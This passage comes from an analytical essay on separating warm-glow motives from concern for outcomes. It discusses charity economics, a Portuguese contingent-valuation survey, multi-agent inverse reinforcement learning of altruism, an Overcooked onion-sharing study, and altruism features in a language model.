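Suppose the business pays $20 an hour and an hour of volunteering is worth $10 to the charity. A person who volunteers for an hour gives up $20 in wages, but they could instead work that hour, donate $10 and keep $10, leaving the charity equally well off. Someone who cared only about the charity's total would never volunteer at these rates. Lilley and Slonim treat the $10 lost by volunteering as the minimum the person paid for warm glow.

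Some participants received a certificate showing how much the charity gained from their decision, and others received one showing the time and money they had given up. Showing the charity's gain led to greater crowd-out and less wasteful choices, while showing participants their sacrifice led them to give more in total.

The theorems about watching a person in two environments assume that the reward function stays the same. If one environment comes with an appeal about results and the other with an appeal that thanks donors for their sacrifice, the person's weight on warm glow may differ between them, which would violate this assumption. A learner that ignores the difference will get both motives wrong.

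### Removing warm glow from survey answers

A survey can't easily change who pays, so Nunes and Schokkaert (2001), in *Warm Glow and Embedding in Contingent Valuation*, tried to measure each respondent's warm glow with a questionnaire. In 1997, interviewers asked 1,678 people across Portugal about protecting a coastal nature park from tourist development. Separate groups valued the park's wilderness areas, its recreation areas or both together. Instead of naming a sum, each person said yes or no to two suggested amounts, from which Nunes and Schokkaert estimated average willingness to pay:

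| Programme | Mean, in escudos |
|---|---|
| Wilderness areas | 9,800 |
| Recreation areas | 7,600 |
| Both | 9,300 |

The answers failed the scope test, since protecting both areas was not worth significantly more than protecting either one.

Respondents also rated their agreement with 26 statements about nature, recreation and giving. Nunes and Schokkaert used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, to reduce the ratings to three scores. They interpreted these as interest in using the park, concern for nature in its own right, and warm glow. People with higher warm-glow scores were willing to pay more.

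They then calculated what each person would have offered with the lowest possible warm glow, that of a "Mr. Scrooge" who gets no pleasure from giving. The adjusted sums were much lower. These sums passed the scope test and a stricter test that required the values of the two programmes to add up to the value of both together.

The report calls this taking out the warm glow, but the calculation doesn't subtract a fixed sum. The equation is in logarithms, so it shrinks each answer by a proportion:

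adjusted sum = stated sum × e^(−δ × (person's score − lowest score)).

Here δ measures how strongly the warm-glow score raises willingness to pay for a particular programme. If δ were the same for all three programmes and the groups had similar scores, the adjustment would shrink all the averages by the same proportion, and they would differ proportionally as little as before. The adjusted sums could pass only because the equation allows a different δ for each programme. A fixed amount of warm glow could produce these differences in δ, since it adds proportionally more to a small value than to a large one.

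However, a fixed glow doesn't explain the raw averages well. If each answer contained the same glow, w, and the outcome values of the two areas added up exactly, w would be 9,800 + 7,600 − 9,300 = 8,100 escudos. That would leave 1,700 for the wilderness, −500 for the recreation areas and 1,200 for both areas. The averages are noisy, so this doesn't rule out a fixed glow, but it shows how much the result depends on the more flexible equation.

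The adjustment assumes that the lowest scorer feels no warm glow, although agreement with a set of statements has no natural zero. It also assumes that the score measures warm glow, not a broader attitude. Nunes and Schokkaert chose a method that makes the three scores uncorrelated, but people who love nature probably also enjoy helping it. The method has to divide what those two feelings share between the scores, and Kahneman and Ritov would say that the two feelings can't be separated.

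Nunes and Schokkaert told some respondents that the payment would be a donation and others that it would be a tax, and this made little difference to the answers. If warm glow comes from giving freely, respondents should have offered more when the payment was a donation.

### Watching the same agents with different partners

Machine learning researchers have approached the problem by changing the people around the person they study. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe agents that care about their own rewards and about each other's. In a group of n agents, agent i receives

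R_i = r_i(s, a_i) + λ_i/(n − 1) × Σ r_k(s, a_k).

The sum runs over the other agents in the group. The intrinsic reward r_i depends on the state s and on the agent's own action a_i. The altruism level λ_i is 0 for an agent that ignores the others, 1 for one that values their average reward as much as its own, and negative for one that wants to harm them.

Warm glow is a reward for one's own act, so it belongs in r_i and not in λ_i. Consider two cooks who can each give up 1 point of their own to help a partner. One is an altruist with λ = 0.75. The other has λ = 0 but gets a warm glow worth 3 points from helping:

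| Cook | Reward for helping if the partner gains 4 points | Reward for helping if the partner gains 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | −1 + 0.75 × 4 = 2 | −1 + 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 |
| Warm-glow cook | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 |

Both cooks help a partner who gains a lot, but only the warm-glow cook helps one who gains little. The model would represent the warm-glow cook as a selfish agent who likes helping.

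Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing a single group leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous in the same way as under reward shaping, even if the altruism levels are known. Behaviour determines every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant if there is one more agent than a game has places for, and each agent plays in two groups whose members behave differently enough. The difference must satisfy a rank condition like the one that Rolland and colleagues derived for environments.

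The proof assumes that agents know what the others want, care about all partners equally and have reached an equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing only their own behaviour. It also assumes that the learner knows how random the agents' choices are.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on simulated agents. One set of tests used randomly generated games for three players, with 512 states. Another used a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two of three chefs worked together at a time. These are the errors of their main method in estimating altruism, on a scale where random guessing scores 1:

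| Test | One group observed | Several groups observed |
|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Cooking game | 0.076 | 0.008 |

In the cooking game, observing several groups also reduced the error in the inferred intrinsic rewards from 0.225 to 0.016. In the random games, one group was nearly enough for a different method, which had an error of 0.059. But that method assumes that agents play exactly the kind of equilibrium that generated the data.

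The researchers then used the inferred rewards to build an AI partner with an adjustable altruism level. With their main method, raising the level made the other chef better off, although the training data came only from selfish or slightly hostile chefs. With an earlier method, trained on one group, raising the level didn't help the other chef and sometimes made that chef worse off. Confusing an agent's own tastes with its concern for others can therefore produce an AI partner that hinders the people it was meant to help.

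These agents followed the same reward equation that the learner assumed, so the tests don't show that the equation describes people. The equation would also be awkward to apply to the birds, because they aren't agents whose choices reveal their rewards. A person's wish for living birds would so have to go into r_i, alongside the warm glow.

The equation also builds in a form of scope insensitivity. Because it averages the other agents' rewards, an altruist gains the same λ when the only other agent receives a point as when 200,000 others each receive one. This does no harm in these tests, where every group has the same size, but a learner that used the equation for groups of different sizes would give a benefit to everyone the same value, whatever the group's size.

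### An onion-sharing game with human players

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, applied IRL to people who played another version of *Overcooked*. They recruited 300 US residents, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each participant cooked onion soup for 60 seconds beside a computer-controlled chef with a separate score. The other chef had to walk further for onions and sometimes called for help. Participants could leave an onion for the other chef on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, which left them less time to make their own soups.

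In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues cut the recordings from this round into 2,958 short traces, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it down. In 476 of these, the onion went to the bridge.

A neural network learned a reward function for each group from 18 numbers describing the state of the game, including the participant's position and direction, the number of onions in the pot, whether an onion was on the bridge and whether the other chef was holding one. Both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the pot. The Latino group's function assigned more value than the White group's to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion.

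Although those two features describe states, rewards for them don't necessarily reflect outcome values, because in this round onions reached the bridge only when the participant put them there. A reward for "an onion is on the bridge" fits a person who enjoys sharing just as well as one who wants the other chef to succeed. The features also leave out the other chef's score, which is the outcome an altruist would care about most.

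A high value for the other chef holding an onion may reflect what that chef happened to be doing when participants chose to share, even though it looks like better evidence of concern for the outcome. Each trace ends when the participant puts the onion down, so the learner has no data on whether the other chef picks it up or makes soup with it.

Oliveira and colleagues also applied the learned rewards to six new kitchen layouts that changed only how much effort sharing took. The Latino reward function favoured sharing more than the White one in every layout. No people played these layouts, so the test shows that the difference between the functions persists but does not show that either predicts human behaviour. To separate the motives, the researchers could instead have varied whether a shared onion reached the other chef, or had a third player supply onions as well.

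Participants who received onions from the other chef in the second round shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first. People's willingness to help may therefore change during the observations, which makes it harder to combine evidence from several rounds.

### Testing language models for warm glow

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of 100 units of money Llama 3.1 8B would give to an anonymous recipient. The model gave 46.4 percent on average, compared with about 28 percent in human studies. The researchers found internal features that differed between prompts asking for a generous decision-maker and prompts asking for a selfish one. Strengthening the features linked to generosity moved the model's gifts towards an equal split and made it more generous in other economic games.

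An equal split could mean that the model is equalising outcomes or that it has learned to give away about half of whatever it receives. Bolton and Katok's two versions would distinguish the two explanations. A model that equalised outcomes would give $8 when it had $18 and the recipient had $2, and $5 when the amounts were $15 and $5. One that always gave 46.4 percent of its own money would give $8.35 and $6.96, so its gift would fall by only $1.39 when $3 moved to the recipient. That would resemble warm glow, although the model might be repeating a common share from its training data.
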